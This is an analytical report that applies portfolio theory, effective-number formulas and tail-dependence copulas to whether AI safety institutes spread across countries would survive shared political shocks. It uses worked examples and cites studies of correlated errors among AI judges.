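# Tail dependence and the limits of spreading AI safety institutions across countries

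## Why AI safety work is spread across countries, and what the spread is meant to protect

Governments and nonprofits in several countries now test advanced AI systems and study the harm those systems could do. One reason to spread this work across countries is to protect it from political change. If a new government closes an institution or cuts its funding, those in other countries can continue. Investors spread their money over many assets for a similar reason, but assets that look unrelated in calm years can collapse in the same month, a pattern statisticians call tail dependence. Whether AI safety institutions share that weakness depends partly on what they do and what their work requires.

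### The institutions

The UK and the US announced the first government AI safety institutes in November 2023, around a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Japan set one up in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes all three as technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no power to regulate. Their main activity is safety evaluation, in which staff give a model sets of tasks to learn how it behaves and what it can do, especially where it might help someone carry out a cyberattack or misuse chemistry or biology. The institutes also research better ways of testing, help write industry standards, and advise their own and other governments. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK institute, recalls in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that within days of his arrival colleagues wanted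 him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of international safety promises.

Independent evaluators do similar testing from outside both government and the AI companies. Their position grew stronger in 2026. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) reports that by September key AI companies had committed to letting outside evaluators see their operations. That month more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on what would make such arrangements credible. Under its terms, no AI company should own or govern an evaluator or do other significant business with it, no evaluator should take payment that depends on its findings, and evaluators should keep full editorial control over what they write.

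On 21 November 2024 ten government bodies met in San Francisco and founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Italy and Germany are not members, although they had signed the statement of intent at a summit in Seoul that May. The US government announced in September that Kenya would take the last place (CSIS, *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, 2024). The United States was the first chair (ANSI, *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners*, 2024).

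The members agreed to work together on research, testing, shared guidance and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the network's name, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The same ten members still belonged in July 2026, when they completed their first joint guidance for third-party evaluators, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports. The network is a forum for sharing methods and results, and its founding statement does not commit members to taking over the work of one that drops out.

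### What an institution can lose

A body's safety capacity consists of the staff, money, computing power, access to models, legal powers and freedom to publish that it needs to find and report dangers in AI systems. The UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is unusually well supplied with the first four. It lists more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in funding per financial year, priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources, and access to leading models before their release. Most of its counterparts started with far less. The US institute had $10 million for 2024/25, according to *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a September 2024 brief from the Centre for Future Generations.

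A finance ministry or parliament sets an institute's budget, while access to models has mostly come from the companies that build them. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed to share models with the UK institute before deployment. A foreign government can also interfere with this access. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a US ban applied to non-US nationals, and G7 leaders were discussing a scheme to exempt a limited number of "trusted partners". One government's decision can therefore affect evaluators in many countries, even when their own governments have changed nothing.

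Legal powers are what AI safety institutions most often lack. In 2024 the EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, was the only body in the Centre for Future Generations' comparison that could regulate. Freedom to publish matters because finding a danger protects few people outside an institute if the institute cannot report it. Some limits on publishing are sensible. Canada's institute has argued for the greatest possible transparency about evaluations while withholding details that could help an attacker, such as test material on biological weapons.

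A political shock is a change of government, policy or priorities that sharply cuts or redirects an institution's capacity. In this report, an institution fails when it loses most of its useful capacity in a given period, such as a year or a term of government. A change of name, such as the network's in 2025, does not count as a failure. An institute could keep its name, offices and half its staff and still fail if it lost the access to models that made the staff useful.

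### The hedging argument

To hedge is to hold something that keeps its value when something else loses it. Applied to AI safety institutions, the argument for hedging across countries has four premises:

1. Politics can take away safety capacity in any one country.
2. Capacity in other countries would survive that loss.
3. The surviving capacity could do the lost work.
4. The protection is worth what it costs.

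If all four hold, it makes sense to build institutions in several countries. This numbered form is a reconstruction. The nearest published version concerns a different kind of institution. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2023) proposed a group of nonprofit research laboratories in many democracies, funded mostly by governments, to develop defences against dangerous AI. He called the arrangement "a safeguard against political downturns" because if one democracy fell, the others would have comparable AI power and could keep the balance.

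Bengio attached conditions that are easy to overlook when borrowing the idea. The laboratories would share their progress, so that if one were lost, the others would still have its knowledge. They would also be independent of any single authority, because such an authority would restore the single point of failure he wanted to remove. He also proposed an umbrella organisation that would set standards for all the laboratories and might pool computing resources and some of the money. Pooling would weaken the protection, because anyone who disrupted the pool would disrupt every laboratory that drew on it.

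Politics can clearly take away a country's capacity for AI safety work. Before the US election of November 2024, the Centre for Future Generations pointed out that Congress decided the American institute's funding each year, which tied it to short-term politics, whereas the UK had committed funds until 2030 and Canada had budgeted for five years. Writers in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many AI safety researchers, have worried about worse than a small budget. An anonymous post on the movement's forum, *Are US EAs prepared for democratic backsliding*, suggests that rich AI businessmen could use the state to weaken advocates of AI safety, and that government departments could lose their skilled staff. Benevolent_Rain (2025), in *Have your views on moving abroad changed in the last 12–24 months?*, noted that much of the movement's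 money, talent and organisation is in the United States, and proposed that groups in stable democracies write visa guides or host legal entities for people and organisations that might need to leave.

The third premise, that surviving institutes could do the lost work, is weaker than the number of members suggests, because the network's capacity is not divided equally among the ten. If the UK institute failed, a small institute elsewhere could not take on its workload without more staff and computing power, and it would have to win the AI companies' trust before getting early access to their models. No other member could enforce the EU's AI Act. Some of the work also depends on being inside a particular government. Irving describes a good deal of his former institute's influence as advice to British officials and ministers, much of it behind the scenes, and an institute in Singapore could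 hardly replace that. General research on testing methods and published findings about models used worldwide transfer much more easily between countries.

### Other reasons to spread, and the price

Many advocates of spreading AI safety work have reasons unrelated to hostile governments, such as avoiding groupthink. *AI Safety's Berkeley Bubble* describes the cluster of safety organisations around San Francisco Bay as an echo chamber, where people are too alike and too deferential to point out flaws in a plan. Irving makes a related complaint about the AI companies. When he worked at DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside a company. He now thinks that safety teams at AI companies follow a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink, and that independent organisations could pursue the others. Spreading the work geographically helps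 with this only if people in the new places think differently, so a branch office whose staff trained in Berkeley and read the same papers would add little.

Another reason for the spread is to reach more talented people. *AI Safety Hub Free Agency*, an August 2026 proposal by the founder of a hub in Lisbon, would send experienced organisers for three to six months to cities that have no AI safety community. It counts only seven such communities in Africa and argues that many capable people lack the money or the passport to move to London or San Francisco. The proposal does not mention protection from political shocks, but it lists the risk that a new hub might drift from the field's values once it loses touch with the centre. One reader doubted the whole scheme, arguing that a hub needs local knowledge and networks, and that existing support programmes could give local founders the same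 help with more capacity.

The case for concentration is that people do better work near others in their field. *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021) followed 109,846 inventors in the United States, where the ten largest clusters in computer science held 69 percent of that field's inventors. Inventors who moved to a city with a large cluster in their field then produced noticeably more patents, and better ones. Patents are a rough stand-in for safety research, and the study compares American cities, so it doesn't measure how much a second institute abroad would reduce productivity. It does suggest that splitting researchers into ten small groups would reduce their productivity more than splitting them into two large ones.

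Anecdotes from the field are consistent with Moretti. In the replies to *Say nay to the Bay as the default*, an older forum post in favour of centring the effective altruism movement on the American East Coast, several people defended the Bay Area because the leading AI companies, the funders and the other organisations were there. One recalled that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established safety nonprofit, had looked into moving to the cheaper town of Bellingham, Washington, and quietly dropped the plan because the existing community mattered too much. Another wanted the movement to spread across more hubs and countries as a hedge, particularly outside North America and Western Europe. Nobody in the exchange quantified the benefits or drawbacks, and the value of the hedge depends heavily on how often institutions in other countries would survive when one failed.

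### Why a count of countries is not enough

The second premise is a claim about joint failure, meaning what happens to the other institutions in the same period in which one fails. A list of members doesn't show this.

Two hypothetical institutions, A and B, each have a 20% chance of failing in a given period, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic. Over 100 periods, each would fail in about 20. Their failures are independent if learning whether one has failed doesn't change the chance that the other has. In that case, B would also fail in about a fifth of the 20 periods in which A fails, so both would fail in about four. The chance that two independent events both happen is the product of their chances, here 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%.

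Now suppose that B fails in eight of A's 20 bad periods. B still fails in 20 periods out of 100 overall, but its chance of failing when A has failed is 40% instead of 20%, which makes it a considerably worse backup for A.

Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together on average, on a scale from -1 to 1. For two institutions that each fail with probability p and both fail with probability q, it equals (q - p²) / (p(1 - p)), where p² is the chance that both would fail if their failures were independent. Here p is 0.2 and q is 0.08, so the correlation is (0.08 - 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.25. A negative correlation would mean that one institution's failure made the other's less likely, as might happen if researchers who lost their jobs in one country strengthened the institute in another.

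| How the failures are related | Both fail | Exactly one fails | Neither fails | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4 periods | 32 periods | 64 periods | 0 |
| Partly related | 8 periods | 24 periods | 68 periods | 0.25 |
| Always together | 20 periods | 0 periods | 80 periods | 1 |

Every row has two institutions and 40 failures in 100 periods, and only the overlap differs. Periods in which neither fails also become more common as the correlation rises, so a few years without trouble are poor evidence that the institutions are independent.

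The gap widens as institutions are added. Ten bodies, each with a 20% chance of failure in a given period, would all fail together about once in ten million periods if they were independent, and once in five if a single cause determined whether they all failed. Counting the members does not show which case applies. The real network is somewhere in between, and its members are clearly not independent. France, for example, belongs to the European Union, which has its own seat.

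Governments' attitudes to AI safety have also shifted at around the same time. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* describes how a series of summits that began in Britain in 2023 with a focus on safety had become, by the Paris meeting in early 2025, an "AI Action Summit" at which the American vice president said he had not come to talk about safety. Its possible explanations include changes of government and a stronger sense of competition over AI. An election mostly affects one country, but a race to build AI affects many governments in the same years, so it may be a common shock, meaning one event or trend that hits institutions in several countries in the same period.

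## Partial correlation: how it limits what more institutions can add

The correlation between members of the international network is partial, meaning that it lies between 0 and 1. (In statistics, "partial correlation" also means the correlation left between two quantities after allowing for a third.) Mathematics used in finance since the 1950s shows that, if every pair of institutions is equally correlated, adding more of them soon brings little further benefit.

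### The variation that remains

Suppose five institutions have equal safety capacity, each has a 20% chance of failing in a given period, and the failures of any two have a correlation of 0.25. These figures are again illustrative, because government institutes are too new for anyone to estimate how their failures are correlated.

If each institution scores 1 when it keeps its capacity through the period and 0 when it fails, the average score is the share of the group's capacity that survives. Over many periods this share averages 0.8, regardless of the correlation or the number of institutions. Splitting a fixed amount of capacity among more institutions therefore doesn't raise the average share that survives, but it can make the share vary less from period to period.

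The usual measure of how much something varies is its variance, the average squared distance from its mean. An institution scores 0.2 above the mean in 80% of periods and 0.8 below it in the other 20%, so its variance, written s², is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. Two institutions also have a covariance, which is positive if they tend to do well or badly at the same time. If both have variance s² and their correlation is r, their covariance is rs², which here is 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04.

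To find the variance of the average of N institutions, imagine a square grid with a row and a column for each one. The N cells on the diagonal pair each institution with itself and contain s². The other N(N - 1) cells pair two different institutions and contain rs². Adding up all the cells and dividing by N² gives:

variance of the average = [Ns² + N(N - 1)rs²] / N² = s²[r + (1 - r)/N]

With five institutions, the five diagonal cells add up to 0.8 and the other 20 also add up to 0.8, so the variance is 1.6/25 = 0.064. With ten, the diagonal cells add up to 1.6 and the other 90 to 3.6, so the variance is 5.2/100 = 0.052. Doubling the number of institutions removes less than a fifth of the variance.

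As N grows, the term (1 - r)/N shrinks towards zero, but r does not change. Even with a thousand institutions, the variance in the example therefore cannot fall below 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04, which is the variance with four independent institutions.

Harry Markowitz drew attention to this limit in *Portfolio Selection* (1952), the article that founded modern portfolio theory. He rejected an older rule under which investors could spread their money among the securities with the highest expected return and rely on the law of large numbers to deliver almost exactly that return. Markowitz objected that the returns on securities were "too intercorrelated" for diversification to eliminate all variance. He later called the limit the "law of the average covariance" in *Markowitz Revisited* (1976). Krause's university lecture slides, *Limits to diversification*, work through the algebra for an equally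 weighted portfolio. In finance, systematic risk is the part that remains after diversification, and unsystematic risk is the part that diversification can remove. For AI safety institutions, a management scandal that ruins one institute would be unsystematic, while a loss of interest in safety across many governments would be systematic.

Markowitz's mathematics also supports diversification. Kritzman's textbook chapter *The Nobel Prize* points out that a portfolio varies less than its parts do on average, unless they are all perfectly correlated. A portfolio split equally between two equally risky, uncorrelated securities has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) nearly 30% lower than either security alone. At a correlation of 0.25 the reduction is still about 21%, so a second institution is well worth having on this measure.

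### The effective number

A more intuitive way to express the same result is to ask how many independent institutions would give the same variance. The average of n independent institutions has variance s²/n. Setting this equal to the variance of the correlated group and solving for n gives the effective number:

effective number = N / (1 + (N - 1)r)

For the five-institution example, this is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.25) = 2.5. As N grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/r.

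| Institutions | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Ceiling | none | 10 | 4 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.25, the second institution adds 0.6 to the effective number, the sixth adds 0.17 and the eleventh adds less than 0.07. Ten equal institutions count as about 3.1, and adding more can never bring the total above 4. At a correlation of 0.5, the second institution adds 0.33, and the limit is 2.

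Real portfolios behave much as the formula predicts. Medo, Yeung and Zhang (*How to quantify the influence of correlations on investment diversification*, 2008) studied the 30 large American companies in the Dow Jones index from April 2004 to December 2007. The average correlation between their daily returns was 0.322, so by the formula the 30 stocks were equivalent to 2.9 uncorrelated stocks. The researchers checked this by dividing the average variance of the individual stocks by the variance of the index, which gave 3.3.

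The same limit applies when the aim is to pool information. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of sources with related errors is only as informative as a smaller set of independent ones, and that the upper bounds "tend to be remarkably low". Recent examples come from AI judges, language models that grade the output of other models. Developers often let several judges vote, hoping their errors will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families of models and found an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. The nine were the equivalent of 2.18 independent judges, with a ceiling of about 2.6. Kohli also tried every smaller panel of these judges, and the results closely followed the formula. Panels of five averaged the equivalent of 1.96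 independent judges, so the last four added only 0.22. In *RoPoLL* (2026), a study of 13 judges, the average correlation was 0.49 on two sets of test questions and 0.71 on a third, which puts the ceilings at about 2 and 1.4.

These correlations are between the errors of computer programs, so they can't be used as the correlation between governments. But they show that separate ownership is weak evidence of independence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared advanced AI judges from several companies and found that judges from different companies shared their errors about as much as judges from the same company. Three of the most accurate judges, each built by a different company, had an average correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

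Overestimating independence can also do more harm than underestimating it. Medo and colleagues modelled an investor placing many simultaneous bets whose true correlation was 0.2. Assuming too high a correlation slowed the growth of the investor's wealth only slightly, but assuming zero correlation could make the wealth shrink, because the investor then staked too much. A government that cut its own institute because it trusted institutes abroad as backups would make a similar mistake.

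### When a newcomer is different

The ceiling of 1/r depends on each new institution being as closely correlated with the old ones as they are with each other. Adding an institution that answers to different pressures can raise the effective number above 1/r. Medo and colleagues show that if a portfolio consists of uncorrelated blocks and the investor divides the money among them optimally, the portfolio's effective number is the sum of the blocks' effective numbers.

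If a sixth institution joins the five-institution example and is as correlated with the others as they are with each other, the effective number rises from 2.5 to about 2.7. If the newcomer is unrelated to the other five, the average correlation across all pairs falls to about 0.17 and the effective number rises to about 3.3, an increase more than four times as large. Making the unrelated newcomer twice the size of each of the others would raise the effective number to 3.5, the sum of 2.5 for the original five and 1 for the newcomer.

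Hossain and colleagues saw something similar with their judges. Six advanced models counted as only 1.9 independent judges. When the researchers added five smaller models whose weights anyone can download, the panel counted as 3.8, because the two groups made rather different mistakes. But the smaller models were individually much less accurate, and a majority vote of three advanced models was still correct slightly more often than a majority vote of all eleven. An unusual institution might likewise make the group more diverse but be worse at the work.

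It is hard to tell which additional institutions would face different risks from the existing ones. An institution in a distant country might depend on the same AI companies as the others, while a privately endowed nonprofit near a government institute could face quite different political risks.

### Institutions of unequal size

The formulas so far treat every institution as equally large, which the real ones are not. If institution i holds a share wᵢ of the group's capacity, and the shares add up to 1, the correction is to replace 1/N with the sum of the squared shares, H:

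variance of the total = s²[r + (1 - r)H]

effective number = 1 / [r + (1 - r)H]

H is the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. With N equal shares, H = N × (1/N)² = 1/N, and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

If one institution holds 60% of the capacity and four others hold 10% each, H is 0.36 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.40. With a correlation of 0.25, the effective number is 1 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.40), or about 1.8. If the five were independent, their unequal sizes alone would reduce the effective number to 2.5, the same value that a correlation of 0.25 gives when the sizes are equal.

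Adding more small institutions would hardly help here. If the largest kept its 60% and a thousand tiny institutions split the remaining 40%, the effective number would still be only about 1.9. It would rise to 2.3 if the four existing small institutions grew until each held 15%, which would bring the largest down to 40%.

In *A Novel approach to portfolio construction*, Di Matteo, Riso and Zoia (2026) describe a more general version, which they credit to Choueifaty and colleagues. It multiplies each asset's share by its volatility before measuring concentration. By analogy, a large institute would contribute less to the group's variation than its size suggests if it had secure long-term funding, and more if it depended on a yearly vote.

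All this assumes that each institution's share can be measured. Budgets are the obvious measure because governments publish them, but institutions also need things that money can't always buy. Suppose the five institutions have equal budgets but only one has access to new models before their release. Measured by budget, their effective number is 2.5. For testing unreleased models, the one with access holds the entire share, so H and the effective number are both 1, whatever the correlation. Legal powers raise the same problem. When the EU AI Office was the only body in its comparison group that could regulate, the group's effective number for enforcement was 1, and bigger budgets for the others would not have changed that.

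Calculating a separate effective number for each kind of work therefore makes more sense. The same group might count as 2.5 for published research on testing methods and as 1 for enforcing the law. Money is a better guide over longer periods, because a well-funded institute can hire staff and negotiate for access. However, companies may release several new models before it succeeds.

### Ordinary variation and rare disasters

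The effective number describes how much the surviving share of capacity varies around its average. Variance reflects periods when more capacity survives than usual as well as periods when less does, and it combines frequent small losses and rare large ones in a single figure. The hedging argument is about the rare large losses, when several institutions fail in the same period and little capacity is left to take over their work.

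Kohli's nine judges show how poorly the effective number describes such cases. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, but independent judges would have been expected to do that less than once. Treating the panel as 2.18 independent judges with the same average error rate, about 0.325, predicts too many such questions, about 86 (0.325 to the power of 2.18, times 1,000). Hossain and colleagues likewise warn that their own figure doesn't mean 3.5 judges could replace all ten. They also found that when errors were concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation could fall even as the majority's decisions became less reliable.

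The formula uses only the average correlation between pairs, and that average doesn't determine how often three, four or all five institutions fail together. Two groups with the same size, failure rate and average correlation have the same effective number of institutions, but one may lose all its institutions at once much more often than the other.

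## Tail dependence: why average correlation does not reveal the risk of total loss

A total loss occurs when every institution in the group fails in the same period. How likely this is depends on whether failures cluster in the worst periods, a pattern statisticians call tail dependence.

### Measuring dependence in the worst cases

Suppose X and Y are yearly scores for the safety capacity of two institutions, with low scores bad. Choose a small fraction q, say 5%, and look only at the years in which X is among its worst 5%. In some share of those years, Y will also be among its own worst 5%. The share is 5% if the two are independent and 100% if their worst years always coincide. The coefficient of lower tail dependence is the value this share approaches as q shrinks towards zero:

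lower tail dependence = limit, as q → 0, of P(Y is in its worst fraction q, given that X is in its worst fraction q)

Replacing "worst" with "best" gives upper tail dependence. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) writes both coefficients as limits of this kind. Hedging depends on the lower coefficient, because institutions that all do well in the same years don't weaken the hedge. A coefficient of zero means that the share of extreme losses that coincide approaches zero as the losses become more extreme, though some may still coincide.

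Garcia and Tsafack (2009), in *Dependence Structure and Extreme Comovements in International Equity and Bond Markets*, interpret the tail dependence coefficient as the probability of the worst event in one market given the worst event in another. They note that markets can crash together even when their correlation is low, which leaves investors less diversified than they appear to be. The coefficient doesn't depend on the size of each market's losses, because it measures those losses only against that market's own record.

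A copula is the usual tool for separating how each institution behaves from how the institutions are linked. The first step is to replace each score with its rank, expressed as a fraction from 0 for the worst year to 1 for the best. Every institution's ranks are then spread evenly from 0 to 1, however erratic its scores, so any pattern in how the ranks pair up must come from the link. The copula C(u, v) is the probability that X's rank is at most u and Y's rank is at most v. Lower tail dependence is the limit of C(q, q)/q as q approaches 0.

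Copulas affect how likely institutions are to fail together. Frey and McNeil (2003), in *Dependent Defaults in Models of Portfolio Credit Risk*, study models in which a company defaults on its debts if some underlying value, such as the worth of its assets, falls below a threshold. If every company defaults with probability p, the chance that they all default is C(p, p, ..., p), where C is the copula of the underlying values. For five institutions that each have a 20% chance of failing, the chance of total loss is therefore C(0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), which can differ greatly between copulas.

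### Two copulas with the same correlation

The Gaussian copula comes from the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve extended to several quantities at once. Its tail dependence is zero for any correlation below 1. The Student t copula comes from a similar distribution with more extreme values, and a number called the degrees of freedom, ν, controls how common those are (fewer degrees of freedom mean more extremes). Its upper and lower tail dependence are equal. *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) gives the formula, in which r is the correlation between the underlying values and T is the cumulative distribution function of the Student t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom:

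tail dependence = 2 × T(-√[(ν + 1)(1 - r)/(1 + r)])

With 4 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.5, the square root is √(5 × 0.5/1.5), or about 1.29. A Student t variable with 5 degrees of freedom falls below -1.29 about 12.7% of the time, and doubling this gives a tail dependence of about 0.25. At a correlation of 0, the same steps give about 0.08, so two uncorrelated quantities can still tend to reach their extremes together.

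The two copulas are much more alike in moderately bad years than in terrible ones. The table shows the chance that Y is in its worst fraction q when X is in its own worst fraction q. Both columns use a correlation of 0.5.

| Worst fraction q | Gaussian copula | Student t copula, 4 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 34% |
| 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| Limit | 0% | 25% |

Someone who had seen only ordinary bad years could easily mistake one for the other.

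A construction that Frey and McNeil describe explains the difference. It multiplies a set of normally distributed values by the same random number, which is usually moderate but occasionally very large. If that number has the right distribution, the results follow a Student t distribution. When the multiplier is large, every value moves far from zero at once, and two values that start out uncorrelated will both be far below zero about a quarter of the time. Frey and McNeil suggest interpreting the multiplier as a global factor, such as the banking system's appetite for risk. They report from earlier work that a Student t copula tends to produce many more joint defaults than a Gaussian copula with the same correlations, even when the degrees of freedom are fairly high. *The t Copula and Related Copulas* (Demarta and McNeil, 2005) uses the same construction to build versions of the t copula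 that allow more varied kinds of dependence.

Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann, in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (2010), call correlation a natural measure of dependence for the normal distribution and the wider family of elliptical distributions, but argue that risk managers need to understand other kinds of dependence too. Even for the Student t distribution, which is elliptical, the correlation does not determine the degrees of freedom. *NatPar* (2026), a study of insurance against regional hazards, held the correlation at 0.3 and raised only the tail dependence. The chance of extreme cold in every region at once rose, while the measured correlation hardly changed.

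### Three groups that correlation cannot tell apart

Institutions that either fail or survive allow a simpler demonstration. In each of three versions of the five-institution example, a common shock either comes or doesn't come in a given period. Given the shock or its absence, each institution fails or survives independently of the others. Researchers in credit risk call this a Bernoulli mixture model, and Doria, Luciano and Semeraro (2022), in *Machine Learning in the default prediction of credit portfolios*, give the general formula for the number of defaults. If the shock comes with probability w, and each institution fails with probability a when it comes and b when it doesn't, the formula for total loss among N institutions reduces to:

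chance of total loss = w × aᴺ + (1 - w) × bᴺ

| Case | Chance of the shock | Each fails if it comes | Each fails otherwise | Total loss of five | Total loss of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | no shock | n/a | 20% | 0.03% | 0.00001% |
| Mild | 50% | 40% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| Severe | 10% | 80% | 13.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Complete | 1 in 17 | 100% | 15% | 5.9% | 5.9% |

In every row, each institution fails 20% of the time. In the severe case, for example, 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.133 = 0.2. In each of the three cases with a shock, any two institutions both fail with probability w × a² + (1 - w) × b² = 0.08, so the correlation is (0.08 - 0.04)/0.16 = 0.25 and the effective number of institutions is 2.5. Yet total loss is more than eleven times as likely in the complete case as in the mild one.

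The three cases differ once there is a third institution. If one institution has failed, the chance that any particular other has failed too is 0.08/0.2, or 40%, in all three cases. If two have failed, the chance that a third has failed is still 40% in the mild case, but 67% in the severe case and 77.5% in the complete case. In the mild case, institutions fail only if the shock has come, so a second failure gives no further evidence of it. In the complete case, two failures mean there is a 74% chance that the shock has come and caused every institution to fail.

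The last column of the table helps decide whether to build more institutions. When the shock is the main route to total loss, each extra institution multiplies the chance of total loss by roughly a, its own chance of failing in the shock. In the mild case that factor is 0.4, so going from five institutions to ten makes total loss about a hundred times less likely. In the severe case the factor is 0.8, so it takes about three new institutions to halve the risk. In the complete case the factor is 1, so new institutions exposed to the same shock barely reduce the risk.

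A low correlation does not guarantee a low risk of total loss either. Suppose a shock that destroys all five institutions comes in 1% of periods, and each institution otherwise fails independently about 19.2% of the time, which keeps its overall failure rate at 20%. The correlation between any two is 0.04 and the effective number is 4.3, close to the full five. Yet the probability of total loss is 1.0%, twice as high as in the mild case, where the correlation is 0.25 and the effective number is only 2.5. Ranking the two groups by effective number would therefore favor the one more likely to lose all five institutions.

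De Vecchi, Nendel and Vanduffel (2026), in *Hidden Dependence and Aggregate Tail Risk*, prove a much more general result of this kind. They say that risks have hidden dependence when a model correctly describes how the risks move together except during a rare event in which all of them take their largest values, about which the model gives no information. They show that such risks can be very close to a Gaussian model, by standard measures of distance between distributions, and still produce the worst losses that the individual risks allow. In their application to loans, with known default probabilities and only small departures from a Gaussian copula, the worst case for a common measure of extreme loss could be as large as the total the bank had lent.

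The theorem shows that such extreme dependence is possible, and De Vecchi and colleagues expect the objection that it is unrealistic. They reply that extreme joint movements do occur and that, without enough data on extreme losses, it is right to allow for a wide range of behaviour. This reply is somewhat persuasive for AI safety institutions, because one can imagine specific events such as a worldwide turn against safety work or the loss of access to every leading model, even if nobody can say how often they would happen. But the theorem is no reason to think such events likely, and a planner who always assumed the worst would conclude that no number of institutions was worth having.

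### When one survivor is not enough

Total loss is the right thing to worry about only if one surviving institution can do what is needed. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, explicitly make the same assumption about the techniques developers use to keep an AI system from causing harm. They imagine ten techniques, each sufficient on its own, so that safety is lost only if all ten fail. They then compare seven real techniques against seven ways of failing and tentatively conclude that many of the failures are shared, though with notable variation. They argue that research should often favour a technique that fails in different conditions from the rest over one that fails less often but in the same conditions.

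Institutions are different because some of their work needs more than one of them. The table gives the chance that at least a given number of the five institutions survive a period.

| Survivors needed | Independent | Mild | Severe | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 99.97% | 99.5% | 96.7% | 94.1% |
| At least 2 | 99.3% | 95.6% | 92.5% | 93.9% |
| At least 3 | 94.2% | 84.1% | 88.8% | 91.6% |
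| At least 4 | 73.7% | 66.8% | 77.9% | 78.6% |
| All 5 | 32.8% | 53.9% | 44.0% | 41.8% |

Of the three cases with a shock, the mild one is the safest and the complete one the most dangerous if the work needs only one survivor. The order reverses if it needs three survivors.

This is because all three groups average one failure per period in the long run but differ in how those failures are bunched. In the complete case, the shock is rare but causes five failures each time, so there are fewer failures in the other periods. Three or more institutions fail in only 2.7% of the periods without a shock. The mild case has no catastrophic shock, but the failure rate rises to 40% every second period, and a majority of the institutions fails in about 32% of those periods. Spreading the failures over many periods therefore makes it less likely that every institution fails at once, but more likely that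 a majority does.

The same effect appears in credit risk. Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro (2019), in *Model Risk in Credit Risk*, worked out every possible pattern of joint default among 100 similar borrowers with a given default rate and correlation. One of their measures is roughly the number of defaults that a lender can be 99% sure of not exceeding. For very safe borrowers, each with a 0.3% chance of default, the highest possible value of this measure was 22 defaults at a correlation of one sixth and 7 at a correlation of five sixths. The higher correlation concentrates defaults in periods too rare to affect the measure, so a lender who relied on it would think the more correlated loans safer.

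The relevant row of the table depends on the work. Preserving knowledge requires only one surviving institution. If institutions share their test methods and results, any one of them can keep the records and some trained staff, then help others rebuild after the shock. One survivor may also be enough to warn the world about a dangerous model that is used everywhere, if it has access to the model and is free to publish its findings.

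Other work needs several institutions. When an AI company disputes an institute's finding, the finding is much harder to dismiss if a second and third institute can repeat the test. Joint guidance, like the advice for third-party evaluators that the international network completed in 2026, is influential partly because many governments agree on it. One small institute also could not test every important new model in time. Bengio's proposal for research laboratories in many democracies probably needs several of them to survive, since its purpose was to keep a balance of power and a single surviving laboratory might be too weak to do that.

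Some functions fit neither description because only one institution can perform them. For example, only the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, so the chance of losing that function is the chance that this office fails. The table is also based on five equal institutions. If they are unequal, the survivors may be able to do little even when "at least three survive".

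Which pattern of failure is worse therefore depends on what the institutions are for. An occasional shock that destroys everything is worst when they hold knowledge that could not be recovered. Frequent moderate shocks may do more damage to routine joint testing, which can restart after an interruption.

### How wide the range is

The three cases were chosen for illustration. If we know only that each of the five institutions fails 20% of the time, the chance of total loss can be anything from 0 to 20%. It is zero if, for example, the institutions take turns failing, one in each period, and 20% if they always fail together. It can't be higher than 20%, because a total loss requires every institution to fail, and each fails only 20% of the time.

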